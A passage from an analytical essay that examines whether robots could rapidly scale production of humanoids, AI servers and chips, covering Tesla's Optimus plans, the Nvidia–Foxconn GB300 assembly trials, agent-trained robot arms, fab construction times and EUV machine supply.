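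The target of 20,000 robots a week comes to 1.04 million a year, which would require the whole Fremont line to run at full capacity. The date is uncertain. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives the end of 2027, but Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* quotes Musk as saying it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer". If Fremont makes 100 robots a week at first, which is purely a guess, output would have to double about every eight weeks to reach the target by the end of 2027. A new line can grow that fast because it starts from almost nothing, but hundreds of suppliers would have to keep pace.

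Most of the equipment is in place, but getting about 10,000 components and production parts to work properly is harder. In a transcript published by AllMind AI, Musk says that Tesla could buy wheels and windscreens for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but that with Optimus, "there is no supply chain." Tesla therefore makes many parts itself, and it has approved three suppliers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, for mass production. If Optimus needed the same gears as Denain and Rivière's simple robot, building a million a year would take 6 million planetary gearboxes, twice current world output. Tesla designs its own gearboxes and may need a different mix, but either way someone will have to build a lot of new capacity.

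The robot's design isn't finished either, although Tesla has installed most of a production line for a million robots a year. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* reports that parts of the design are still changing, and Tesla is also working on wear, reliability and the software for unfamiliar tasks. The hands remain the hardest part. Teslarati reported Musk saying much the same in October 2025, so Tesla has not solved the problem in a year of work.

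Tesla's first Optimus robots will collect training data rather than replace workers. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks and record data at what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy. Twenty thousand robots would exceed the world's humanoid output in 2025. Tesla gets driving data from millions of customers' cars, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. It expects to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027, initially for dangerous or repetitive industrial work.

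### How many humanoids companies sell

Independent counts are new and differ in what they include. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, first counted humanoids in 2026. It found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. This is less than half of Denain and Rivière's 16,000, but the IFR leaves out consumer robots. It also leaves out any robot shorter than 140 cm, according to its press release on LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

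The number of humanoids at work is lower than even the smaller figure. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said that many humanoids were bought by research institutions and by companies that wanted to generate training data. Carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

Growth in China is nevertheless very fast. Koetsier reports in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* that the Shanghai company AgiBot took two years to ship its first 1,000 robots and another year to reach 5,000, then shipped 5,000 more in a single quarter. Its average monthly shipments therefore rose from about 330 to nearly 1,700. AgiBot attributes the jump to a more mature supply chain, standardised manufacturing and commercial demand. As with UBTech's orders, though, the shipments don't show how many of the robots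 do useful work.

The American company Agility Robotics has been much slower. Denain and Rivière estimate that its factory, RoboFab, makes 150–500 humanoids a year, or 1.5–5% of its target of 10,000. This is a useful precedent for Tesla because it shows how far below its stated capacity a humanoid factory can run.

Bank of America expects the industry to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If AgiBot ships 5,000 a quarter, it would account for 20,000 of the 2026 total, and other companies would need to ship the remaining 70,000. Forecasts have become more optimistic. *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (Interesting Engineering, 2026) reports that in January 2024 Goldman Sachs didn't expect shipments to reach 1.4 million a year, four times its previous forecast, until 2035.

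### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière consider a more dramatic case, in which humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Money would then be no obstacle, and they ask how many robots a year factories could be making by the end of 2030. Their answer does not address how likely such a breakthrough is.

The estimate starts from wars, which have produced similar surges in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before its Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, a 2.2-fold increase in the annual growth factor. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose about 1.4-fold. Output of wheeled robots, most of which are vacuum cleaners, currently grows 1.22-fold a year and doubles in 42 months. If demand raised that growth factor 1.4-fold, output would grow 1.71-fold a year and double in 16 months. A 2.2-fold increase in the growth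 factor for robot arms would make their output double in about ten months.

Denain and Rivière's range of 10–16 months per doubling comes from calculations like these and covers arms, wheeled robots and drones. It is slightly optimistic for arms, which would need about 20 months to double if the effect were as small as it was for Soviet tanks. Humanoid output already doubles every six months, but from such a small base that the trend is weak evidence about future growth. Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months, which gives 200,000 humanoids a year when the surge begins. The wartime comparison then implies 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

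Limits on factories and parts lower that figure. Building a new factory takes 6–9 months in China if cost is not a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies can convert a car plant in 6–10 months. Tesla went from making the last cars at Fremont to making the first production-quality robots in under six months, but only at low volume. Because construction would take up much of 2028, Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

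Binder cites this work as supporting 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but that range is only the ceiling set by gear supply, assuming gear output rises 10- to 30-fold. The overall estimate is lower because the factories also have to be ready in time. Even the cautious figure, which assumes that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, would provide Altman's first million robots within a year. Building those robots is therefore a less demanding part of his proposal than what they would have to do afterwards.

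Factory space is a problem for Tesla's target of making 10 million robots a year at a single new factory in Texas. Denain and Rivière assume 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, close to the figure for cars. At that density, Tesla would need about 110 million square feet, which they equate to 20 factories the size of its existing Texas plant. The new factory would have to be enormous or use its space far better than a car plant does. Even the assumed density is optimistic, because it assumes an output of 6,000 robots a year at RoboFab, at least 12 times the current level.

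### Robots that build robots

People would do most of this work at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000–120,000 to run them. Replacing 120,000 factory workers one for one would take 1.2% of a year's robots, or 2.4% if each robot worked at half human speed. But this would do little to increase output, because gears and factory space would run short long before assembly workers did. To speed up growth, robots would have to help make the gears, the machine tools that cut them and the factory buildings.

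Robot arms already help to make other robots. Humanoids contribute much less, and even UBTech relies on other equipment for final assembly at its own factory. Apptronik, the maker of the Apollo humanoid, uses the contract manufacturer Jabil as its worldwide production partner. This gives Apptronik access to large factories without building its own, but it doesn't require Apollo to do any of the work. Production of some parts is also hard to automate. A six-axis force sensor, which measures pushes and twists in every direction, needs careful calibration, and McKinsey finds little automation in its production.

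Conventional industrial robots show how slowly a robot population can grow even when robots help to make robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose by 9% in 2025, to more than double the figure of seven years earlier. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* puts the number in use at 5.08 million and new installations at 603,000. The total rose by only about 420,000, which implies that about 180,000 old robots left service and that nearly a third of the new ones only replaced them.

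Almost all the growth in installations came from China, where they rose by 20% to 354,000. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) put the 2024 world total at 542,000, so installations outside China were just under 250,000 in both years. The IFR expects 655,000 worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, installations would double in about ten years. These figures reflect how many robots factories want to buy, and manufacturers could probably make more if demand surged.

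## Robots assembling AI servers

Server assembly is one of the few stages of the AI supply chain where companies have published results for robots working on AI hardware itself. Workers at this stage fit many small connectors and flexible cables by hand, a skill that humanoids in car factories have not yet demonstrated.

### How a rack goes together

The GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's main AI systems, is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, Nvidia's accelerators) and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the system has 1.5 million parts, weighs two tons and costs $4 million.

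Most of those parts are tiny electronic components. On a surface-mount line, machines print solder paste onto a bare circuit board, set the components on it and melt the solder in an oven. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron began mass-producing GB300 compute boards in July 2026 at a new plant in Fort Worth, Texas, which cost nearly $700 million (Lee 2026, *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard*).

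The boards then go into trays, shallow metal drawers that slide into the rack. A GB300 NVL72 has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, and nine trays of switches that link the GPUs. Workers fit boards, cooling plates, power bars and cables into the trays. At a Dell factory that made the previous model, employees then slid the trays into racks and tested the systems, according to Nvidia's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*.

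*Humanoid Robots to Assemble NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72* (AleksandarK, 2025) overstates how automated the early steps of server production are when it says that making chips, circuit boards and servers needs little or no human intervention, and that only the final assembly of racks requires people. The software company DeepHow is developing an AI agent for Foxconn that follows the complex movements involved in assembling GB300 boards, and Foxconn would have little use for it if machines did all the work. Nvidia says the agent helps to raise the share of boards that pass their first test by 3%.

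Cables remain manual work because a cable rarely hangs the same way twice. A fixed machine can push a rigid part into place thousands of times a day because the part and socket are always where the programmer expected them. To plug in a cable, a robot has to find the plug, turn it the right way, bring it to a socket that its fingers may hide, and push hard enough to latch it without bending a pin. The cable pulls on the plug throughout. Practising in simulation is also difficult because it depends on modelling contact accurately, which Nvidia considers critical for tight-tolerance tasks such as inserting connectors.

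A busbar, the solid metal conductor that distributes power, is rigid, unlike a cable, but a robot has to line it up with many screw holes at once.

### The GB300 trial

In early October 2026, Nvidia published the results of a project with Foxconn to automate two server assembly jobs, in a post about "machines that make machines". In one job, the robots had to pick up a busbar, put it in place and fasten it with screws at 16 points. In the other, they had to plug in two large and two small connectors with cables attached. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* reports that Nvidia's robotics laboratory in Seattle and its Isaac engineering team worked on the project. They gave the robots 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, force sensors, and a vision model that locates small connectors despite reflections. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the fullest results.

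| Task | Success in trial | Target | Time in trial | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the busbar | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in connectors | 90–95% | Not given | About 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

Raising the busbar success rate from 95% to the 99.5% target means cutting failures by nine-tenths. Nvidia had already reported a 90% average success rate in real-world tests of SRSA, an earlier method for teaching robots to assemble parts, so the hard part is getting from about 90% to the reliability a factory needs.

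A tray needs all four connectors in place to work. If the published rate applies to each cable and failures are independent, all four connections would succeed in 66% (0.90⁴) to 81% (0.95⁴) of trays, and between a fifth and a third of trays would have at least one bad connection. The four cables would take about 160 seconds, more than twice the target. Adding the busbar would bring the total to 320 seconds and lower the share of trays with no faults to 62–77%.

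The rate might instead apply to the full set of four, in which case 90–95% of trays would have every cable in place and each cable would succeed 97–99% of the time. Failures may also be related, since a tray that sits slightly crooked could spoil several connections at once and concentrate the faults in fewer trays. At 90% per cable, the share of trays with all four connected could range from 60%, if no tray had more than one fault, to 90%, if all four cables always failed together.

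The robots' speed relative to people is less clear. World Journal and udn's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%* report a cycle time at most twice a skilled worker's, but they list it alongside the 124-second and 72-second targets, so it may be a target too. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia and Hon Hai (Foxconn's formal name), robots improved the success of these steps. ServerNews gives no success rate for people, so the improvement could be over earlier attempts at automation.

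The press also disagrees about where the robots worked. World Journal says they worked on the production line and greatly improved yield, the share of units made without defects. According to ServerNews, the project focused on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its computing systems before they ship to customers. ServerNews also reports that the technology is not ready for mass use, partly because the robot arms still have trouble coordinating when they plug in connectors. ServerNews's account is more convincing because it includes the missed targets and explains the choice of test trays. The trays' design changes quickly and volumes are fairly small, so a line built around one fixed layout would not pay for itself.

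### Retries and inspection

A failed connection doesn't always make the tray fail, because the robot can try again if it notices that the plug hasn't latched and nothing is damaged. The table assumes that the robot notices every failure, each retry takes another 40 seconds, and a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt.

| Attempts allowed per cable | All four connected, at 90% per attempt | All four connected, at 95% per attempt | Average time for four cables |
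|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 81% | 160 seconds |
| 2 | 96% | 99% | 168–176 seconds |
| 3 | 99.6% | 99.95% | 168–178 seconds |

Retries add little time because most cables don't need one. But their assumed success rate is optimistic, since whatever caused the first failure, such as a kinked cable or a reflection, may still be there. If only half of second attempts worked, allowing two attempts per cable would connect all four cables in 81–90% of trays. ServerNews does not say whether the trial's figures already include retries. If they do, the remaining failures are ones that retrying did not fix, and further attempts will help much less.

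Inspection matters because a robot can't correct a fault it doesn't detect. A plug can look fully inserted and still be loose. If a tenth of connections fail on the first attempt and inspection misses one in 20 of those failures, each cable has a 0.5% chance of a hidden fault, and about 2% of trays have at least one when they leave the robot. A later electrical test should catch most of these, but someone then has to take the tray off the line and find the cause.

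Human workers make similar mistakes. The *NVIDIA Case Study* by Instrumental, which sells inspection software, lists badly routed and unsecured cables among the faults its system finds on Nvidia's server trays. Operators can then fix these on the spot, which avoids repeated tests and rework.

A robot can save a lot of labour before it can work alone. At a 90–95% success rate per cable with no retries, it leaves a person an average of 0.2 to 0.4 cables to plug in per tray, instead of four. Someone still has to be close by, and one worker might look after several robots only if faults are quick to find. The remaining cables matter most for a supply chain that is supposed to expand without people, because they still need a worker.

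### Removing the cables

Nvidia and its suppliers have also avoided the problem by removing cables. Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300, has a compute tray without internal cables, as Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) note in *Vera Rubin*. At its technology fair in October 2026, Foxconn (2026) promoted a tray design with no cables, hoses or fans. Boards in such trays can plug directly into one another, and a machine can push two rigid parts together much more easily than it can guide a plug on a loose cable.

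udn reports that a Foxconn subsidiary built Vera Rubin racks for Microsoft on a "100% automated" production line. It doesn't list the steps on that line or the number of people who run it, so the phrase is weak evidence that nobody touches the racks. Removing cables from the tray also leaves the rack's own power, network and coolant connections.

Even so, the redesign probably helps automation more than raising robots' skill by a few percentage points would. It supports Binder's view that production can change to suit machines, so robots may not need to match human hands. It also means that what the trial's robots learned will be useful for less time. Foxconn expects steady demand for Nvidia's GB series at least into 2027, but Vera Rubin should become its main product that year.

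### Humanoids in Houston

Foxconn's best-known robot project involves humanoids. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia products could be made using humanoid robots for the first time*, citing a 2025 Reuters report, said that Foxconn and Nvidia were discussing using them at a new Houston factory that would make GB300 servers. The companies aimed to start using the robots in the first quarter of 2026. Foxconn had reportedly trained robots to pick up and place objects, insert cables and do assembly work.

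The start date slipped slightly, and the first tasks were simpler than planned. In March 2026, Foxconn engineer Wei-Jiun Lee said that the company would put "fewer than 10" humanoids on a Houston server line in mid-April (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). At Nvidia's annual conference, Foxconn showed wheeled robots with fixed grippers moving parts, driving screws and handling materials. Cable insertion was no longer among the tasks, and Lee had no timeline for harder ones. Another Foxconn manager said that the company would still need to collect data after deployment, so the first robots will partly serve to gather training data for later ones.

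On 30 October 2026, the chairman of Foxconn's industrial subsidiary told Reuters that the company had deployed "more than 10" humanoids at its Texas facilities for "internal use". Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026) reports that the subsidiary had introduced two wheeled models that month, one that lifts things vertically and one that bends at the waist for assembly, loading and unloading. Foxconn also plans to use humanoids outside Texas.

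In six months, the number of robots rose from just under ten to just over ten. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston alone, and ServerNews puts its share of the world AI server market at over 40%, so this few robots do not visibly affect its output. Foxconn has not published how fast the robots work or how often people have to step in.

A separate project in Houston uses software from Skild AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia and SoftBank. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reported in March 2026 that Skild's model would run robots on the lines where Foxconn builds racks with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. The newspaper describes the software as a general-purpose "brain" for industrial robots. Skild wants to control many kinds of robot with one model instead of engineering each task separately. The article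 mentions no humanoids, so these robots probably don't belong in the humanoid count. The companies called the project an early commercial deployment, but the article includes no results from the line.

### Coding agents as robot engineers

Engineers must teach the robots again for each new server design. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) could do much of that work. The researchers, from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight identical stations. Each had two robot arms with simple jaw grippers, several cameras, a computer and its own agent.

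At the start of each task, people set the requirements, recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and judged the agents' early work. The agents used this to write programs that checked whether an attempt had succeeded and put the parts back for the next one. They then worked without human direction, reading research papers, changing the training code, testing the result on the robot and studying what had gone wrong. They also copied useful changes from one another.

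The four tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, cutting a zip tie, and fitting a GPU into a motherboard. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate for the first three, but only "a high success rate" for the GPU. The agents began the GPU task with written notes from the pin experiment. After each attempt, the reset program returned the robot to the start of the hardest phase, so the GPU result mainly concerns the final insertion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* identifies the part as a desktop graphics card, whereas the GPUs in a GB300 tray arrive already mounted on the compute board.

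The 99% is not comparable with the 95% from the Foxconn trial. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports that the robots had up to eight attempts. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% within eight. ENPIRE's retries were not independent, because the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong. Recovery is a useful skill that robots trained by imitation often lack, but the time eight attempts take also matters in a factory.

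The agents had to insert pins successfully 50 times in a row. That is demanding for a research project, but it is weak evidence of the reliability a factory needs. A robot with a true success rate of 94% would still pass this test about one time in 20, and showing a success rate of at least 99.5% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 600 trials without a failure.

More robots made learning faster but less efficient. Going from one station to eight cut the time for the pin task from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, and for the block from roughly five hours to two. Total robot time therefore more than tripled in both cases. The agents' computing use also grew faster than the number of stations, and each robot spent more time idle while its agent read the others' work.

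All three agents solved the block task in a simulator, but two failed on the physical robots when they could only write control rules and not train a neural network. The robots also used the force on their grippers as a rough substitute for touch, which was crucial for detecting slips. This partly answers Brooks's objection about vision, at least for small rigid parts, though none of the four tasks involved plugging in a loose cable.

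How much humans helped is slightly unclear. Xiao and colleagues describe the fleet as running unattended, with grip limits so that a bad contact stalls the arm instead of breaking something. But they thank five people for "fleet operation" in their acknowledgements.

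## Building and running chip factories

The chips in an AI server come from some of the most automated workplaces in the world. A modern fab repeats the same few operations on silicon wafers 300 mm across. One machine deposits a thin film. A lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, and others etch away the uncovered material, fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, heat the wafer, clean it and polish it flat. After many rounds, the circuits are complete and the wafer goes on to testing, cutting and packaging.

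Wafers travel in sealed pods, usually 25 to a pod. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the pods between machines, software assigns each pod's next destination, and a small robot arm lifts out the wafers when a pod docks. Using humanoid robots to carry the pods would be worse than this system. Chipmakers automated wafer handling because people shed dust that ruins chips, and because the patterns on chips are too small to position by hand. It was also easy to automate, since every wafer has the same shape and every pod docks in the same place.

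### The people in a fab

Labour is a small part of a chip's cost. The McKinsey Global Institute models a fab that makes 400,000 wafers a year with an older process. Equipment accounts for about 35% of the cost, materials for 25%, construction and utilities for 10–15% each, and labour for less than 10%. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider*, puts labour at less than 2% and equipment at well over two-thirds. The newest fabs have much more expensive machines, which probably explains most of the difference. By either estimate, free labour inside the fab would make wafers only slightly cheaper. These labour shares cover only the fab's own staff, because the wages of the people who build the fab and its machines are part of the construction and equipment costs.

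Chipmaking employs many people even though labor is a small share of the cost of making chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 83,000 employees at TSMC, 87% of them in Taiwan. Experience matters a great deal in maintenance, fault-finding and process development. According to the McKinsey Global Institute, fab workers in Taiwan are roughly 30% more productive per hour than those in mainland China.

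Some of these jobs involve manual work, such as replacing a worn part in a cramped machine. Others consist mostly of reading data and deciding what to try next, so AI software could do them without a robot. Fully automating a fab would require both robots and AI software.

### Four years and $22.6 billion

Building a fab takes far more labour than running one. TSMC has applied for a tax break on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* lists the planned spending by year.

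| Year | Buildings | Machinery and equipment | New permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.73 billion | – | 0 |
| 2028 | $2.59 billion | – | 757 |
| 2029 | $5.28 billion | $0.65 billion | 1,110 |
| 2030 | – | $9.05 billion | 232 |
| 2031 | – | $3.36 billion | 0 |
| 2032 | – | $0.96 billion | 0 |

Commercial production would start in 2031 and reach full scale in 2032. TSMC has not committed to the site. The budget may also be too low, since Tom's Hardware estimates that a fab of this class costs $25–35 billion for every 20,000 wafers of monthly capacity.

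A consultant's model for the project gives an average of 9,841 construction workers between 2027 and 2029, with a peak of 18,134. That is about 29,500 person-years of work, as much as the 2,099 permanent staff would do in 14 years. State officials have not checked TSMC's projections. But even if the construction figure is twice the true number, chipmakers that doubled their capacity every year with today's methods would need several times as many people to build fabs as to run them. Robots that can pour concrete, weld pipe and pull cable would therefore save much more labour than robots in the clean room.

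Fab construction in Texas looks slow by historical standards. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days | – |
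| China | 701 days | 675 days |
| Americas | 736 days | 918 days (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days | – |

These times exclude permitting and design. American fabs built in the 1990s took an average of 665 days to build, and that average rose by 38% over the next two decades. Size seems to make little difference. China's 32 largest fabs, which can each process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 655 days, less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

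Industry estimates for Asia are lower. The McKinsey Global Institute gives 12–16 months from the start of construction to first production in Taiwan and mainland China, and more than 24 months in the United States and Europe. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, gives 19 months for Taiwan, but that figure includes permits and design and ends when Exyte hands over the building. First production can mean a few trial wafers, made long before the fab is full of machines.

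### Where more labour would save time

More workers could save the most time in constructing the building. The McKinsey Global Institute attributes Asia's faster construction largely to longer working hours and to stricter rules in the West, and Exyte also cites a less experienced Western workforce. Robot crews working around the clock could plausibly halve the three years of construction in the Texas plan. Permits would still take time, although the McKinsey Global Institute thinks they add only a few months because builders can start some work while they wait.

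Finishing a fab building sooner helps only if the machines also arrive sooner. According to Manufacturing Dive, TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by the time Musk announced his own chip project in 2026, but it does not plan high-volume production there until the second half of 2027. Before then, technicians have to install the machines, connect them to gas, water and power, and align them. Robots might speed up some of this work if they learned to do it precisely enough.

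The last interval is the hardest to shorten. Engineers process trial wafers, look for defects, adjust the machines and try again. A wafer takes months to go through the fab, so engineers wait that long for any lesson that depends on a finished chip. Extra engineers can run more experiments at once, but each wafer still spends the same time in the furnaces and etching chambers.

### The machines that print the finest patterns

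Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are a harder limit to overcome than buildings. Inside each machine, 50,000 droplets of molten tin fly through a vacuum every second. A powerful laser made by the German company Trumpf hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors. The mirrors shrink the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, and project it onto the wafer.

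The mirrors in ASML's machines have to be almost atomically smooth, and only Carl Zeiss SMT supplies them. A post on longform.social about ASML's annual report calls this dependence the most important fact in the report. ASML can't expand production unless Zeiss makes more mirrors and Trumpf makes more lasers. VerWey notes that shipping one finished machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

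ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, along with a few newer High-NA machines, which print finer lines. It plans to ship around 65 standard machines in 2026. ASML (2026) intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year. Even that will not meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and some customers already want to order machines for 2030.

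The machines are also getting faster. The current model prints up to 230 wafers an hour, a version due in 2027 will print 260, and MarketBeat (2026) reports a target of at least 330 at the start of the next decade, mainly through a brighter light source. High-NA machines are available nearly 90% of the time, which leaves almost 900 hours a year when they can't work. Better maintenance that raised availability to 95% would increase each machine's output by about 6%.

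### Memory and packaging

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of a dozen or so thin dies connected through the silicon. Advanced packaging joins these stacks to the processor dies through thousands of tiny contacts. If either memory or packaging runs short, finished processors sit in storage.

Both processes are hard to scale because small errors multiply. If each of 12 layers in a stack joins correctly 99% of the time, only 89% of the stacks will work. Manufacturers can test a stack before they use it, but a mistake in final packaging can ruin good processors and memory together.

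Memory makers were expanding quickly in 2026. ASML expects its sales of memory-related equipment to rise by about 75% for the year, though this includes equipment for all memory, not just the kind used in accelerators. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter. They also use EUV machines, so they compete with processor fabs for a limited supply. Samsung's plan to introduce High-NA machines for memory in 2028 could add to the competition.

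TSMC has nearly 20 fabs in progress worldwide, including 13 in Taiwan for leading-edge chips or advanced packaging. It does not separate out a growth rate for packaging from that total, so it is difficult to say whether packaging or EUV machines will be scarcer in 2028.

### How fast the scarcest tool can grow

Suppose that EUV machines are the scarcest tool and that ASML makes 20% more of them each year. Annual output then doubles every 3.8 years (ln 2 / ln 1.2), and in the long run the number of machines in use grows at the same rate. Robots that could put up a fab in a week would not change this, because the finished buildings would stand empty until the machines arrived.

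Faster machines and better chips change it. An increase from 230 to 330 wafers an hour over five years means new machines get about 7.5% faster each year. Chip designers can also get more computing out of each exposure, the printing of one pattern on one wafer. The table uses an illustrative gain of 20% a year from design, and its last row uses ASML's planned growth from 2025 to 2026.

| Yearly growth in machines made | Doubling time, machines alone | With faster machines | With better chip designs too |
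|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 48% | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

These doubling times apply to the computing power that new machines add each year. The number of chips grows more slowly, because some of the added computing power comes from better chip designs.

Designers can also use fewer EUV exposures, but that helps only once. If they cut the number per wafer from 20 to 15, the same machines could print a third more wafers. At 20% annual growth, ASML would need 19 months to add that much capacity by making more machines.

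### The dispute over the bottleneck

In a debate prompted by Binder's first post on growth in an automated economy, one reader thought leading-edge chips could well be the main bottleneck to doubling the world's physical capital, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Doubling chip production every year with current technology seemed especially difficult. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once machines replace human labour. Chips might become the bottleneck only after several doublings.

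Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions. A sector with long lead times could compensate by starting more production earlier. Binder also conceded that he had not examined chipmaking in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of the larger sectors in his data.

The cost of EUV machines supports Binder's first point. ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. At that price, all 65 planned for the year would cost less than the fab TSMC has proposed in Texas. The world could easily afford ten times as many. But a cheap part can still stop production if nobody can replace it, as the "vitamin parts" of the lunar factory showed. Binder's data come from official accounts of how many dollars industries spend on one another's products, which can't show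 that only one company makes a particular machine.

Binder is also right that fast growth is possible despite long lead times, but they make it more expensive. If capacity doubles every year and a fab takes two years to build, chipmakers must start four times as much new capacity each year as they finish. If a fab takes four years, as in the Texas plan, they must start 16 times as much. Someone has to pay for the unfinished fabs and trust that the demand will still be there when they open.

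The evidence that money can speed up the supply of machines is mixed. High demand has already led ASML to plan an increase from 44 standard machines to 65 in one year. But doubling every year from 2026 would require 1,040 machines in 2030, while growth of 30% a year would give about 186. ASML's plans don't show the most it could build, because the company has no reason to prepare for a sixteenfold increase that its customers haven't asked for. In Binder's scenario, customers would ask for that increase, and robots could help both ASML and Zeiss. But nobody has shown that robots can do the work, and new factories would still take years to deliver their first machines.

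Another reader suggested separating the newest chips from the rest. Motor controllers and many other industrial chips don't need EUV, so their production could grow faster. ASML's immersion machines, which print coarser patterns with deep-ultraviolet light, are in greater supply, at around 130 in 2026. But ASML plans to increase their output by only 30% in 2027, the same rate as for EUV.

Much also depends on how many chips it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central assumption is that one server with eight GPUs does the work of about 130 people, or roughly $3,300 of data centre per worker. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, the cost would be $3.3 million per worker, and chips would dominate investment across the economy. Binder accepts that this would be a serious drag, but expects it to fade as AI becomes more efficient.

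An economy that needs few chips per worker could therefore keep doubling its factories and mines for some time while its chip supply grew more slowly. Slow chip growth would limit Altman's proposal more, because his robots are meant to multiply AI hardware. For that purpose, the reader's concern about leading-edge chips fits the current figures better than Binder's confidence.

### Terafab

Elon Musk hopes to expand chip production faster than the industry will by building his own fabs. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, complaining that suppliers would expand only at a rate "much less than we would like." Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* describes a plan to make processors, memory and masks, and to package and test the chips, in a single building. Engineers could then test a chip, change its mask and make a new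 version without shipping wafers between sites. This would save transport time, but processing the wafers would still take months.

Musk eventually wants to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, most of them for data centres in space. He put the world's current output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year, so his goal is roughly 50 times that. If the supply of EUV machines limited chip output and grew by 30% a year, a fiftyfold increase would take the entire industry 15 years, or about 12 with faster machines.

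The project now has two sites. SpaceX broke ground in April on a research fab next to Tesla's car plant in Austin, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). In its October update, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Tesla said construction there was continuing and it planned to commission the equipment in 2027. The main plant is planned for Grimes County, northwest of Houston. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that, at 100 million square feet, it would be five times the size of today's largest building.

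Reports differ on how far construction of the main plant has progressed. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites construction-industry data that put the start in October. But KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives 1 December as the start of the construction window and reports that the county is still reviewing permits. The October date may refer to preparatory work on the site.

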